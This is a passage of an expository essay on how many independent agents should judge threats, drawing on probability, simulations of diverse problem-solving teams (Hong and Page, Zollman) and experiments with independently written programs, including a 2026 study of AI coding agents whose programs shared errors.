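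Agreeing on a plan takes time, especially for a varied group. Suppose each of ten agencies has an even chance each week of accepting a proposal. A single agency takes two weeks on average to accept, but all ten take nearly five. If cases double every week, they grow eightfold during a three-week delay. Armstrong describes international agreements on pollution as the product of long and tedious negotiations, which end when all the powerful parties at least grudgingly accept the result.

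Some threats need the same response from everyone. If a quarantine works only when all ten of a country's ports close, and each port has a 95 per cent chance of closing in time, the quarantine has only a 60 per cent chance of working. If one port tries a different measure, however clever, and it lets the disease in, the quarantine fails.

### One success or one failure

For some threats, a single success is enough. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a treatment and each has a 20 per cent chance of finding one. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one finds a treatment is 89 per cent. If they all pursue the same idea and so succeed or fail together, the chance is only 20 per cent.

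For some risks, a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose ten laboratories store a dangerous virus and each has a 1 per cent chance of a leak in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is 9.6 per cent. If the laboratories all leak together or not at all, it is 1 per cent. The average number of leaks per year is the same in both cases, but independent leaks are spread over more years.

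Many situations have both features. Suppose each agent independently has a probability s of averting a threat and a probability h of causing a disaster, and never does both. The chance that at least one of n agents averts the threat and none causes a disaster is

(1 − h)ⁿ − (1 − h − s)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that nobody causes a disaster. The second term, which is subtracted, is the chance that nobody causes a disaster and nobody averts the threat. For Downer's aircraft, s is 0.9 and h is 0.01, and the best number of engines is two. When s and h are both small, the best number of agents is approximately ln(1 + s/h)/s.

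In *The value of moral diversity*, the research organisation Forethought applies similar reasoning to how many people should hold power over the long-term future if AI allows a small group to seize it. A rare powerholder might have the right values and work hard to promote them, and could achieve a lot by trading with others who care about different things. Forethought's rough estimates of how common such people are range from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. But another rare powerholder might be a "destroyer", willing to wipe out most of what everyone else values. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers.

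If 1 person in 10,000 is exceptionally good and 1 in a million is a destroyer, then by the formula the chance of a good outcome peaks at 95 per cent, with about 46,000 powerholders. If destroyers are as common as exceptionally good people, the peak falls to 25 per cent, with about 6,900 powerholders. Forethought's own model also includes people who compete with the good ones for resources. With destroyers in the model, adding powerholders helps up to about 10,000. After considering other drawbacks and benefits, such as cooperation on shared goals, Forethought puts the best number between 10,000 and 1 million.

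These figures are very uncertain. Forethought calls its range for destroyers a wild guess and thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy so much. It also assumes that powerholders differ as much as people picked at random, though a small group that seized power would probably be more alike. Its best guess is that the ideal number is higher than the number its models give.

Forethought focuses mainly on differences in values, but it also hopes that people with rare values would have insights that others would accept after hearing the arguments. The trade-off seems to apply to differences in models of the world too. Someone with an unusual model may be the only person to notice a danger, or the only one to believe that a disastrous experiment is safe.

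### One decision-maker or many

Some people would avoid these problems by putting one decision-maker in charge. They argue that a central authority could stop rivals from racing and prevent anyone else from taking a disastrous step. In the most extreme version, a single advanced AI system under global control would keep the world stable through surveillance and enforcement. The example of the ten laboratories gives this view some support, since a single decision-maker with the same error rate would make the mistake 5 per cent of the time instead of 40.

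*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes two objections to an AI system that would decide for everyone. The system could not foresee the new patterns of behaviour that would emerge as people responded to its decisions. Even if its predictions were right, its solutions would lack legitimacy because the people affected had no part in choosing them.

The objection about foresight also applies to a group, which may be just as surprised by what people do. It is a reason to disperse decisions mainly when agents can try different policies and learn from the results. The objection about legitimacy is harder to answer, because no improvement in the central model would remove it. Critics of central control also worry that if the authority made a serious mistake or fell into the wrong hands, nobody would have the power to correct it. Forethought warns that a sole ruler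 might hear only from yes-men. It expects that most of the improvement in the quality of reflection would come from moving from one powerholder to between 10 and 100.

Whether central or dispersed decisions are better depends partly on how far their effects spread. Suppose ten regions each need a policy, and any decision-maker has a 5 per cent chance of choosing a disastrous one. With one central decision-maker, there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten regions suffer. With ten independent ones, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one region suffers, but only about 1 chance in 10 trillion that they all do. The average number of regions harmed is the same in both cases. Dispersed decisions therefore protect against total disaster if each policy affects only its own region, but not if one region's mistake affects everyone.

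### Separate judgement and an agreed rule

These results favour having many agents judge separately but follow an agreed rule for when to take irreversible steps. Each agent could still raise an alarm or take small, reversible precautions alone. If at least three of the ten laboratories had to approve a release, the chance of releasing a harmful vaccine would fall from 40 to about 1 per cent. If the vaccine were beneficial and each laboratory had a 60 per cent chance of recognising this, at least three would approve it 99 per cent of the time. Requiring six approvals would lower that figure to 63 per cent.

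Nuclear forces already use a rule of this kind. Bunn notes that at least two people must be present when anyone handles a nuclear weapon, and that Russian nuclear guards require three. A rule like this protects less well against errors the agents share, as when they all trust the same faulty trial.

The rule also restrains a laboratory that has understood something the others missed, just as it restrains a reckless one. If only one laboratory can see why a vaccine is needed, it will have to persuade two others while people fall ill. And the rule fails if someone ignores it. American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to pause recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and the pause held until they met at Asilomar in February 1975 to settle on guidelines. But Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which five nations plan to vote on a geoengineering project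 and one intends to go ahead whatever the result, and they doubt whether the other four should let it vote.

The rule is hardest to apply when waiting can also have irreversible effects. Requiring several approvals makes inaction the default, but an outbreak that spreads while the laboratories deliberate may do more damage than a bad vaccine. The laboratories could agree to require fewer approvals when delay is more dangerous, but those that disagree about the vaccine may well disagree about the danger of delay too.

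## Simulations of teams and research communities

After a group notices a threat, it still has to find a response, and its members may build on one another's ideas as they search. Formulas for averages and alarms do not cover this process. Researchers study it with computer simulations, in which simple programs stand in for people. This lets the researchers change one feature of a group and keep everything else the same.

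The best-known simulation is in Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). A team of randomly chosen agents did better than a team of the individually best agents. Hong and Page summed this up as "diversity trumps ability", and others have since used the result in arguments about hiring, university admissions and democracy.

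### Hong and Page's ring

The simulation uses a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Each point stands for a possible solution to a problem, and higher points are better. An agent consists of three different step sizes from 1 to 12 in a fixed order, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents.

Suppose an agent with steps of 3, 7 and 12 starts at point 112, which has a height of 80. It looks 3 points ahead, finds a height of 62 and stays where it is. It then looks 7 points ahead, finds a height of 91 and moves to point 119. From there it looks 12, 3 and 7 points ahead and finds nothing higher, so its final height is 91. An agent's ability is the average final height it reaches from all 2,000 starting points.

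*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) simulates teams of nine agents searching for high points on 1,000 random landscapes. The first agent searches until it is stuck, the second continues from there, and they keep taking turns until none of the nine can find a higher point. Teams of randomly chosen agents reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best individuals. The gap is only about 2 per cent, but the random team did better on 97.6 per cent of the landscapes.

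Teams of the best agents lose to random teams because their members are too similar. On one landscape, all nine of the best agents had steps of 4 and 12, and together they had only five of the twelve possible steps. Nine random agents have about 11 on average. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) found in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* that nearly half of random ten-member teams had all twelve, so those teams could check every point that any agent could reach.

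The relay resembles a single-alarm rule because the team gets stuck only where every member is stuck. But the ring has no equivalent of a false alarm, because every agent sees the true height of each point and never accepts a lower one. A varied team therefore gets the benefit of its variety without the main drawback, which is false alarms.

### What the theorem proves

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the simulation. It assumes that agents work in relay and share one measure of what counts as a good solution, and it has four main conditions:

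- No agent ever makes a solution worse, and an agent gains nothing by trying again where it has stopped.
- No agent always finds the best solution.
- For every solution except the best one, at least one agent can improve it.
- One agent is better on average than all the others.

The theorem is that, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals from a bigger pool. The mathematician Abigail Thompson explained the proof with a die in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Suppose there are six kinds of agent, one for each face, with unlimited copies of each. A group chosen by 50 throws of the die will contain all six kinds more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A group with all six kinds will always find the best solution, by the theorem's third condition.

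To choose the group of the best, someone throws the die 10,000 times and keeps the 50 best agents. The best kind of agent comes up about 1,700 times, so all 50 are copies of it. Fifty copies do no better than one by the first condition, and one agent sometimes fails by the second, so the random group wins. Thompson thought it unsurprising that a group containing the best agent and five other kinds beats a group containing only the best agent.

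She also found an error in the original version. The third condition, as Hong and Page wrote it in symbols, required only that for every solution except the best, some agent would move away from it. If two mediocre solutions are equally good, one agent might move the group from the first to the second and another might move it back, so the group never improves. The theorem also needs the condition that no two solutions are equally good. Page replied to Thompson in 2015, and Grim and colleagues consider this part of her criticism easy to deal with, noting that Page had already added a sufficient assumption in a 2007 book.

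Romaniega shows that the fourth condition matters too. In one of his counterexamples, two agents tie for best, and each can make progress exactly where the other is stuck. Together they always find the best solution, so no random group can beat them. He also objects to the treatment of copies, arguing that although fifty copies of a program may well repeat the same work, fifty equally brilliant mathematicians would divide it up. With assumptions he considers more realistic, he proves a theorem of the same form in which ability beats diversity.

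In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Daniel Kuehn defended Hong and Page against Thompson's mathematical criticisms, arguing that they were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that she did not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. A theorem can be valid and useful even if its proof is simple. But Page had also told employers to keep this theorem in mind when choosing 200 people from thousands of applicants, and employers cannot hire the same applicant more than once.

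The third condition is a bigger problem for using the theorem to argue for diversity. It requires that for each solution except the best, some agent can improve it, which means the agents have no shared blind spot. The theorem therefore assumes what is in doubt when a group faces an unfamiliar threat. Reijula and Kuorikoski accept the proof but point out that it shows only that suitable group sizes exist. It doesn't help someone choose between more ability and more diversity in a team of ten.

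The simulation does not depend on the theorem and does not meet its conditions. Thompson observes that every agent will get stuck at the second-highest point on the ring unless the highest point is within reach. With steps of up to 12 on a ring of 2,000 points, the chance of that is about 0.6 per cent. Random teams still beat the best individuals, so the simulation is better evidence than the theorem that a varied team can do better even when its members share blind spots.

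### Diversity or randomness

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness. Computer scientists have long known that adding random choices can improve a search. She argued that if diversity were the cause, a team chosen to be as diverse as possible should do even better. She measured diversity as Hong and Page had, by comparing team members' steps position by position, and found that teams with the highest possible diversity did worse than the median random team. She added that one could just as well call the same measure "hostility" and conclude that hostility trumps ability.

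The result depends on how one measures diversity. Agents with steps of (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are as different as possible when compared position by position, yet they have the same three steps. In Thompson's version, which had teams of ten and steps up to 20, a team can get the highest possible diversity score with only ten different steps among its members, while ten random agents have about 16 on average.

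Grim and colleagues instead chose teams to cover as many different steps as possible, and these teams did significantly better than random ones. They also report that their co-author Daniel Singer argued in 2019 that diverse groups clearly beat random groups when diversity is measured in certain ways. This seems to settle the point in favour of diversity, if diversity means the range of things a team can try. A random choice helps only because it usually produces a wide range. The point of Thompson's joke still partly holds, though, because a high diversity score is useless unless it reflects the differences that matter for the task.

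### When skill carries over

On a random landscape, the height of each point is unrelated to the height of its neighbours, so an agent that does well on one landscape is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest that the best agents in Hong and Page's simulation are the luckiest ones. They reserve "expert" for an agent whose success carries over to new problems of the same type, such as someone who can judge the fuel efficiency of next year's cars as well as this year's.

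To create problems of this kind, they made the landscapes smoother by setting random heights only at some points (on average every fourth point for a smoothness of 4) and joining those points with straight slopes. The table shows how often the nine best agents on a landscape had a particular step, averaged over 100 landscapes.

| Smoothness | Step of 1 | Step of 4 | Step of 7 | Step of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
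| 0 (random) | 22% | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 100% | 0.1% | 39% | 62% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0.6% | 34% | 96% |
| 10 | 97% | 23% | 7% | 100% |

On random landscapes, no step size is much better than another. On smooth ones, nearly all the best agents have a step of 1, which lets them climb any slope to the top, and a step of 12, which gives them the best chance of jumping across a valley. These agents do well on most landscapes of the same smoothness.

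Once the smoothness passed 4, teams of the best agents did better than random teams. Their lead was small (0.760 against 0.756 at a smoothness of 6, on a scale from 0 to 1) but consistent. Several other changes shifted the balance back:

- With a smoothness of 8, random teams won again when agents could have steps of up to 24. As a rough rule, they won if the largest possible step was at least three times the smoothness.
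- Larger teams favoured random agents, and smaller teams favoured the best ones.
- Random teams did much better when all members searched from the same point at once and the team moved to the highest point that anyone found. Hong and Page had said that the choice between this method and the relay did not seem to matter.

Mixed teams, with some of the best agents and some random ones, did better in many respects than either kind alone.

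Reijula and Kuorikoski made skill matter in a different way, by adding to the random ring a rising staircase that agents can climb only with steps of certain sizes, such as 5 and 12. Teams of the best individuals did better than random teams when teams were small and when the staircase needed few different steps. Random teams had a slight advantage when the team was large and the staircase needed many. In another model, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no choices, they found no systematic difference between the two kinds of team once agents started from random points and took turns in varying order.

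Simulations of other tasks also give mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* simulates groups that use several clues to choose between two options, and finds that diversity matters more under some conditions and ability under others. It also reviews earlier research and reports that diversity tends to matter more for estimating a quantity, and ability for hard technical or mathematical problems.

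A health agency should rely mostly on people with good records when success against past diseases predicts success against the next one, as it probably does for a new strain of influenza. For a disease unlike any before it, a good record may be mostly luck, so the agency has more reason to choose people who would try different approaches.

The simulation may understate the benefit of variety against an unfamiliar threat. Hong and Page selected their best agents by performance on the same landscape that the team then searched, but a health agency can only choose people for their success against earlier threats. If those threats are no guide to the new one, the nine people it picks will have no extra ability to offset their similarity, and they should lose to a random team by a wider margin than in the simulation.

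But few threats are that unfamiliar. A new virus still spreads through contact, air, water or some other route that epidemiologists know how to study, so some of their skill should carry over. The success of mixed teams suggests adding a few people with unusual methods to a group of experts, rather than replacing the experts.

### Zollman's model and transient diversity

Agents in the ring can see at once which of two points is higher, but doctors who compare two treatments have to try them on patients, and chance may mislead them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this situation in 2007, using an approach from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In his model, each researcher starts with her own opinion about which of two treatments is better and uses the one she prefers. She then updates her opinion based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to,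 and chooses again.

*Challenging the Consensus* (Heydari Fard, 2025) recounts Zollman's finding that densely connected research communities, where researchers see more of each other's results, stopped exploring sooner and settled on worse answers on average. Communities with fewer connections searched more thoroughly before they agreed.

Suppose the old treatment is known to cure 50 per cent of patients, while the new one actually cures 55 per cent. A researcher tries the new treatment on ten patients. She has a 26 per cent chance of curing four or fewer, which would make the new treatment look worse than the old one. If all her colleagues see this result, they may all go back to the old treatment, and then nobody will collect the data that could correct the mistake. If only two colleagues see it, researchers elsewhere may continue to test the new treatment, and news of its success can spread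 later.

Having few connections helps here because it preserves *transient diversity*, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement. The variety has to end, or half the doctors would go on using the worse treatment. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that the same idea applies well beyond Zollman's model.

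In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor narrowed the result, finding that limited communication helps only when the problem is especially hard, for instance because the two options are almost equally good (as reported in Michelini and Osorio, 2025, *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*). The example of the two treatments shows why. If the new treatment cured 70 per cent of patients, the chance of curing four or fewer out of ten would be only 5 per cent. If it cured 55 per cent but the researcher treated 1,000 patients, the chance of curing fewer than 500 would be below 1 in 1,000. In either case, misleading results would be rare, and limiting communication would mostly delay the right answer.

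An unfamiliar threat is often a hard problem in this sense, because the early data are few and ambiguous. But delay may do far more harm in an epidemic than in ordinary research. The model is therefore a better argument for continuing to test several treatments than for keeping results secret. An agency could share all the data and still assign some doctors to each promising treatment, so that one unlucky trial would not end research on any of them.

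### Who should be connected to whom

A group can also preserve variety by changing who talks to whom, without changing the number of connections. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) simulated 100 agents in a ring, each connected to its four nearest neighbours. A solution consisted of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depended on five of the others. A change that improved one part of a solution could worsen another, so agents could easily get stuck on a solution that no small change would improve. In each round, an agent copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour had a better solution, and otherwise tried a small change of its own.

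In one set of simulations, two kinds of agent that could make different changes to a solution were arranged in a ring. The average final score, where 1 is the best possible, was 0.47 when the two kinds were in separate blocks and 0.95 when they alternated. If an agent got stuck with a good solution, a neighbour of the other kind could copy it and improve it.

In another set, all the agents searched in the same way but began with five different solutions. Mixing these solutions around the ring gave better results at first, but the group did best in the long run when the agents were in five blocks of 20, with each block starting from a single solution. Agents inside a block had nothing better to copy, so they explored. This arrangement preserved variety in the group as a whole, because solutions that were poor at first survived long enough for someone to improve them.

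The agents' different ways of searching are a kind of model diversity, while their starting solutions are closer to differences in information. The results suggest that an agency should put people who reason differently in the same team, but let teams with different proposals work separately for a while. Doing both may be hard in practice, since people who reason differently tend to favour different proposals. Gomez and Lazer limit their conclusions to people who are all working on the same problem and can learn from one another, which excludes groups with specialised roles, such as a baseball team.

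Separate groups may matter more once most people have made up their minds. Heydari Fard gives the example of variolation, the practice of infecting people with material from smallpox sores to make them immune. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu saw it in Turkey and introduced it to English doctors in 1721, but they were sceptical. She had it performed on her children and won over a circle of aristocratic women, whose support eventually led to wider acceptance.

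Heydari Fard's simulation has 40 agents, each with four neighbours. Eighty per cent of the agents agree on a solution worth 0.290, and the other 20 per cent agree on one worth 0.619. To model pressure to conform, the simulation calculates how attractive a solution is to an agent as the average of the solution's true value and the share of the agent's neighbours who belong to the agent's group and hold that solution.

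If the minority is scattered, a typical member has no allies among its neighbours, so its solution has an attraction of 0.5 × 0.619, or 0.31. The solution of a majority neighbour with three allies has an attraction of 0.5 × 0.290 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.52, so the minority member adopts the majority's solution. If the minority is clustered, the solution of even a member with only two allies has an attraction of 0.56, which is enough to persuade that majority neighbour. The whole population adopted the better solution in 88 per cent of simulations when the minority was clustered and in 25 per cent when it was scattered.

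Clustering had almost no effect when the majority was still exploring. It also slowed agreement, and it worked poorly unless the minority's members agreed with one another from the start. For the outbreak panel, the simulation suggests that a wastewater analyst with a correct but unpopular warning may do better with a few like-minded colleagues around her than alone among sceptics.

Clusters of agents with the worse solution almost never persuaded the majority. This result depends largely on the assumption that everyone can perceive a solution's true value, which makes it less reassuring about groups such as conspiracy theorists. Real groups can misjudge how good their ideas are, and clustering may make those errors persist.

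### When people want different things

Limiting communication can hurt rather than help when agents have different ideas of what makes a solution good. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan, 2024) simulated 1,000 agents, each with one of up to 20 sets of skills, so a solution that was excellent for one agent could be poor for another. On simple problems, diverse populations reached their best solutions more slowly than uniform ones. On complex problems, they found worse solutions than uniform populations when each agent had about four neighbours, but better ones when each had about 40.

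This is consistent with Zollman's result. Agents who want the same thing tend to copy the same early success, so many connections can end their search too soon. Agents who want different things are less likely to copy the same success, but they need many connections to find the few ideas that suit them. Baumann and colleagues measured success by the average value agents got from their solutions. The network's structure mattered much less for the best solution anyone found, which may be the more relevant measure if one working treatment is enough for everybody.

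Michelini and Osorio reached a similar conclusion for scientists with different but equally legitimate standards. In their simulation, diverse communities did best when everyone was connected and also shared the approaches they had tried and rejected. For example, one laboratory might abandon a vaccine because it needs cold storage, while another that works only with well-equipped hospitals could use it. With full sharing, moderate differences in standards were enough for a diverse community to outperform a uniform one, although the uniform community was ahead for roughly the first 30 to 40 rounds.

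They then repeated the analysis assuming that only one of the standards was correct. Diverse communities never did better than uniform ones, and on average they did worse the more their standards differed. In this model, then, different values give a group no advantage in detecting whether a disease is spreading, because that question has one correct answer. People may reasonably disagree about whether closing schools is a good response, however, and a group whose members have different standards may find policies that suit more people.

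Even in the version with one correct standard, diverse communities did better when they shared everything than when they shared little. But scientists have little reason to publish ideas that did not work for them, so Michelini and Osorio suggest rewarding people whose rejected ideas help someone else.

### What simulations can establish

Hong and Page's ring simulation shows that the best team need not consist of the best individuals, even when everyone knows exactly how good each individual is. A single simulation is enough to refute the general rule that it always does, which would have been natural to believe before their work. Grim and colleagues defend this modest result, that diversity can trump ability, and reject the claim that it generally does.

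Simulations can also show which conditions an effect depends on, and written arguments for diversity often leave these conditions out. Heydari Fard could run 10,000 simulations and change only where the agents were, whereas no historian can rerun the debate over variolation with Lady Mary's supporters scattered around the country. Grim and colleagues could likewise find the smoothness at which random teams lose their lead.

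It is much harder to tell which conditions apply outside the simulations. Nobody knows how to measure the smoothness of an outbreak, so nobody can say whether it is above or below 4. Effect sizes don't carry over either, because a random team's two-point lead on the ring does not correspond to any number of lives or weeks saved.

People have nevertheless used these results to support specific policies. Grim and colleagues mention a brief to the US Supreme Court that used Hong and Page's work to support diversity in the armed forces, and an article that used it to argue against relying on evidence-based medicine alone. Either policy might be right, but a simulation of step sizes cannot show that soldiers from different backgrounds reason differently, or that alternative schools of medicine have useful methods.

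Researchers can partly answer the objection that a result is peculiar to one artificial landscape by testing other problems. Gomez and Lazer obtained the same patterns on a second type of problem, in which agents look for the shortest route through a set of cities, and Heydari Fard tested more than 20 other landscapes. These checks are a form of robustness analysis and share its main limit, because they provide little evidence about an assumption common to every version.

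Nearly all the simulations of search assume that an agent who finds a better solution will recognise it. This is reasonable when people can test answers quickly, but doubtful for an unfamiliar threat, where a correct warning and a false one may look the same for months. In Zollman's model, chance results can mislead researchers, and greater access to one another's results can make the group worse at finding the right answer.

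The simulations also fix in advance what the agents can consider. No agent on Hong and Page's ring can take a step of 13, and Zollman's researchers never think of a third treatment. Such simulations can therefore show how a group might overlook or abandon a good option already available to it, but not how likely a group is to think of a danger that the programmer did not include.

Simulations produce predictions that other methods can check. Grim and colleagues suggest testing whether variety helps large groups more than small ones, and whether mixtures of experts and non-experts do best on some kinds of problem. Both can be tested in experiments with real people, who may argue, misunderstand one another or withhold what they have found.

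## Experiments with independently written programs

Experiments with software can test more cleanly than experiments with human teams whether agents who work separately also fail independently. Researchers can give many programmers the same specification, keep them from communicating, and run all their programs on the same million cases. A trusted reference program supplies the correct answers, so researchers can count every failure and see which programs share it.

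Most of these experiments test *N-version programming*, in which separately written programs vote on the output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed it in the 1970s. By the mid-1980s, two-program systems controlled wing flaps on the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. If the two programs disagreed, the flap system disconnected itself and the railway signals turned red. Voting makes up for programmers' mistakes only if they rarely make the same ones. Some enthusiasts had enough confidence in it to suggest buying programs from hobbyists by mail order.

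### Twenty-seven programs and a million cases

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes, checks 15 conditions (for example, whether certain echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius) and determines whether to launch an interceptor.

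Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The cases were different for each program, because using the same ones could have removed the same errors from all the programs and hidden some of the correlation between their failures.

The programs were very reliable. On a million further random cases, six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The programs averaged about 700 failures each. The worst failed on 9,656 cases, about half of all the failures. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs, nearly all of them intermediate results, differed from the reference program's.

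If pᵢ is the share of cases on which program i fails, and failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given case is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

One can calculate in a similar way the chance P₁ that exactly one program fails, and the chance that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. At the observed failure rates, if failures were independent, this would give about 126 cases in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. Two or more programs actually failed on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations above the expected count. At least three programs failed on 704 cases, compared with an expected count of less than one, and eight failed together on two cases.

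Shared teachers do not explain the coincident failures, because programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, they would be expected to fail together on about 0.3 cases.

Some of the joint failures came from a mistake in geometry. Each program had to check whether three echoes lie on a straight line, which it could do by measuring the angle at one of them. If they are in line, the angle is 0 degrees at either end point and 180 degrees at the middle one. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every case where the second did.

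However, programs with the same mistake did not always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0.05 and 0.1 degrees differ by only about one part in a million, so rounding can make different angles look equal. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but in only eight cases did it cause more than one of them to fail.

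About half of the faults affected two or more programs. The students also reported difficulty with much the same parts of the task, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that watchers fail together because the same cases are hard for them.

Majority voting would still have prevented most failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that groups of three programs deciding by majority would have failed, on average, on 37 of the million cases. The average single program failed 19 times as often. If the programs had failed independently of each other, the groups would have failed on only about one case.

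### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent years criticising the experiment. They said it used a casual development process and too little testing, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. A rigorous process, they argued, would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They also cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, which had produced very few identical faults.

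Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The students had tested their programs themselves, and the 200 test cases only determined which programs entered the experiment. The specification was short because it left the choice of methods open, whereas the critics' 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms. Although one participant had programmed professionally for more than ten years, that participant's program had failures correlated with those of a program by a student with no professional experience.

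Their most important reply was that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same case. The critics had not tested independence. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs did test it, and also rejected it. One of the critics was on the research team for that experiment.

Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument about independence, but their critics had a point about careful development. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a later flight-control experiment with much more thorough testing, in which 11 of 12 programs ended up with no known faults. If a share p of programs is faultless, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen programs are faultless is p²(3 − 2p), which is 98 per cent for the flight-control programs and 13 per cent for Knight and Leveson's. If most programs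 have no faults, it matters much less whether the remaining faults are correlated.

Bishop also thinks the anti-missile task may be close to a worst case for correlation. Many of its conditions are met if any one of many sets of echoes meets them, so a program that misjudges one set still gives the right output whenever another set meets the condition. Suppose another set does so in nine cases out of ten, and two programs each misjudge a set in 1 case in 100, independently. Each program's output is then wrong in 1 case in 1,000. Multiplying these rates predicts that both are wrong in 1 case in a million, but the true rate is 1 in 100,000, because both errors can affect the output only in the same tenth of cases. Two agents can therefore fail together more often than their separate failure rates predict, even if they make their mistakes independently.

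Les Hatton argued in 1997 that voting is still worthwhile, and that three ordinary programs are more cost-effective than one excellent program. Littlewood and colleagues replied that this depends on how the benefit of voting changes as programs improve, which is hard to predict. Leaving out the four worst programs in Knight and Leveson's data reduced the benefit from 19-fold to 7-fold, but leaving out the 15 worst raised it to 92-fold. In the NASA data, the benefit ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold across six operating conditions and was smallest in the condition where single programs failed least.

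### The same task for AI coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for three programs, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight attempts produced a program that passed an acceptance test of 200 cases. Of the other 21, 12 did not produce the required program, five produced one that crashed and four produced one that gave a wrong answer.

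The table compares the results with those from 1986. The last row follows from the failure rates in each experiment.

| Result over a million cases | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Cases on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |
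| Average failures of three programs voting | 37 | 131 |
| Same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The AI agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', but groups of three agent programs were less reliable than groups of three student programs. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of a million cases. The agent groups may have done worse because many of the agents' programs failed on the same cases. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 agent programs all failing on the same 419 cases.

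A three-program vote returns a wrong answer if at least two of the programs make the same error. Eighteen of the 48 programs shared one error, so at least two of them appear in 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three, or 31 per cent, which is enough to produce the average of 131 failures. Before voting, this error accounted for about 157 of the average program's 387 failures, so voting reduced its effect only slightly. Voting removed almost all of the other 230 failures. These came mostly from one very poor program that failed on 10,469 cases, and the other two members of a group could nearly always outvote it.

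Ron and colleagues emphasise that 11,844 of the groups (68 per cent) never failed. Among single programs, 56 per cent never failed, so voting made a perfect record only somewhat more likely. It was much better at preventing the worst results, since no group failed on more than 419 cases.

If engineers instead treated any disagreement as a warning, the shared error would go unnoticed only in the 816 groups (about 5 per cent) where all three programs made it. This rule suits a system with a safe fallback, like the railway signals that turn red, but it also stops the system whenever a single program is wrong.

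The shared error was again in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this error would report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 2, although they do.

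Ron and colleagues trace the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits the two conditions involving angles better than it fits the failures involving circles. The specification allows a program to measure either the angle between two lines or the angle on the other side of them, and rounding can make the two methods disagree in borderline cases. The wording about circles seems clear enough, and the programs got the geometry wrong.

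Using different languages or agent systems helped a little at most. Within each language, two or more programs failed together on 419 cases, where 3 to 24 would be expected if failures were independent. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same cases in 65 per cent of pairs from the same agent system and 55 per cent of pairs from different systems. None of the accepted programs from one system, OpenAI's Codex, failed. An engineer could have used one of them alone, but would have learned this only by running the million cases.

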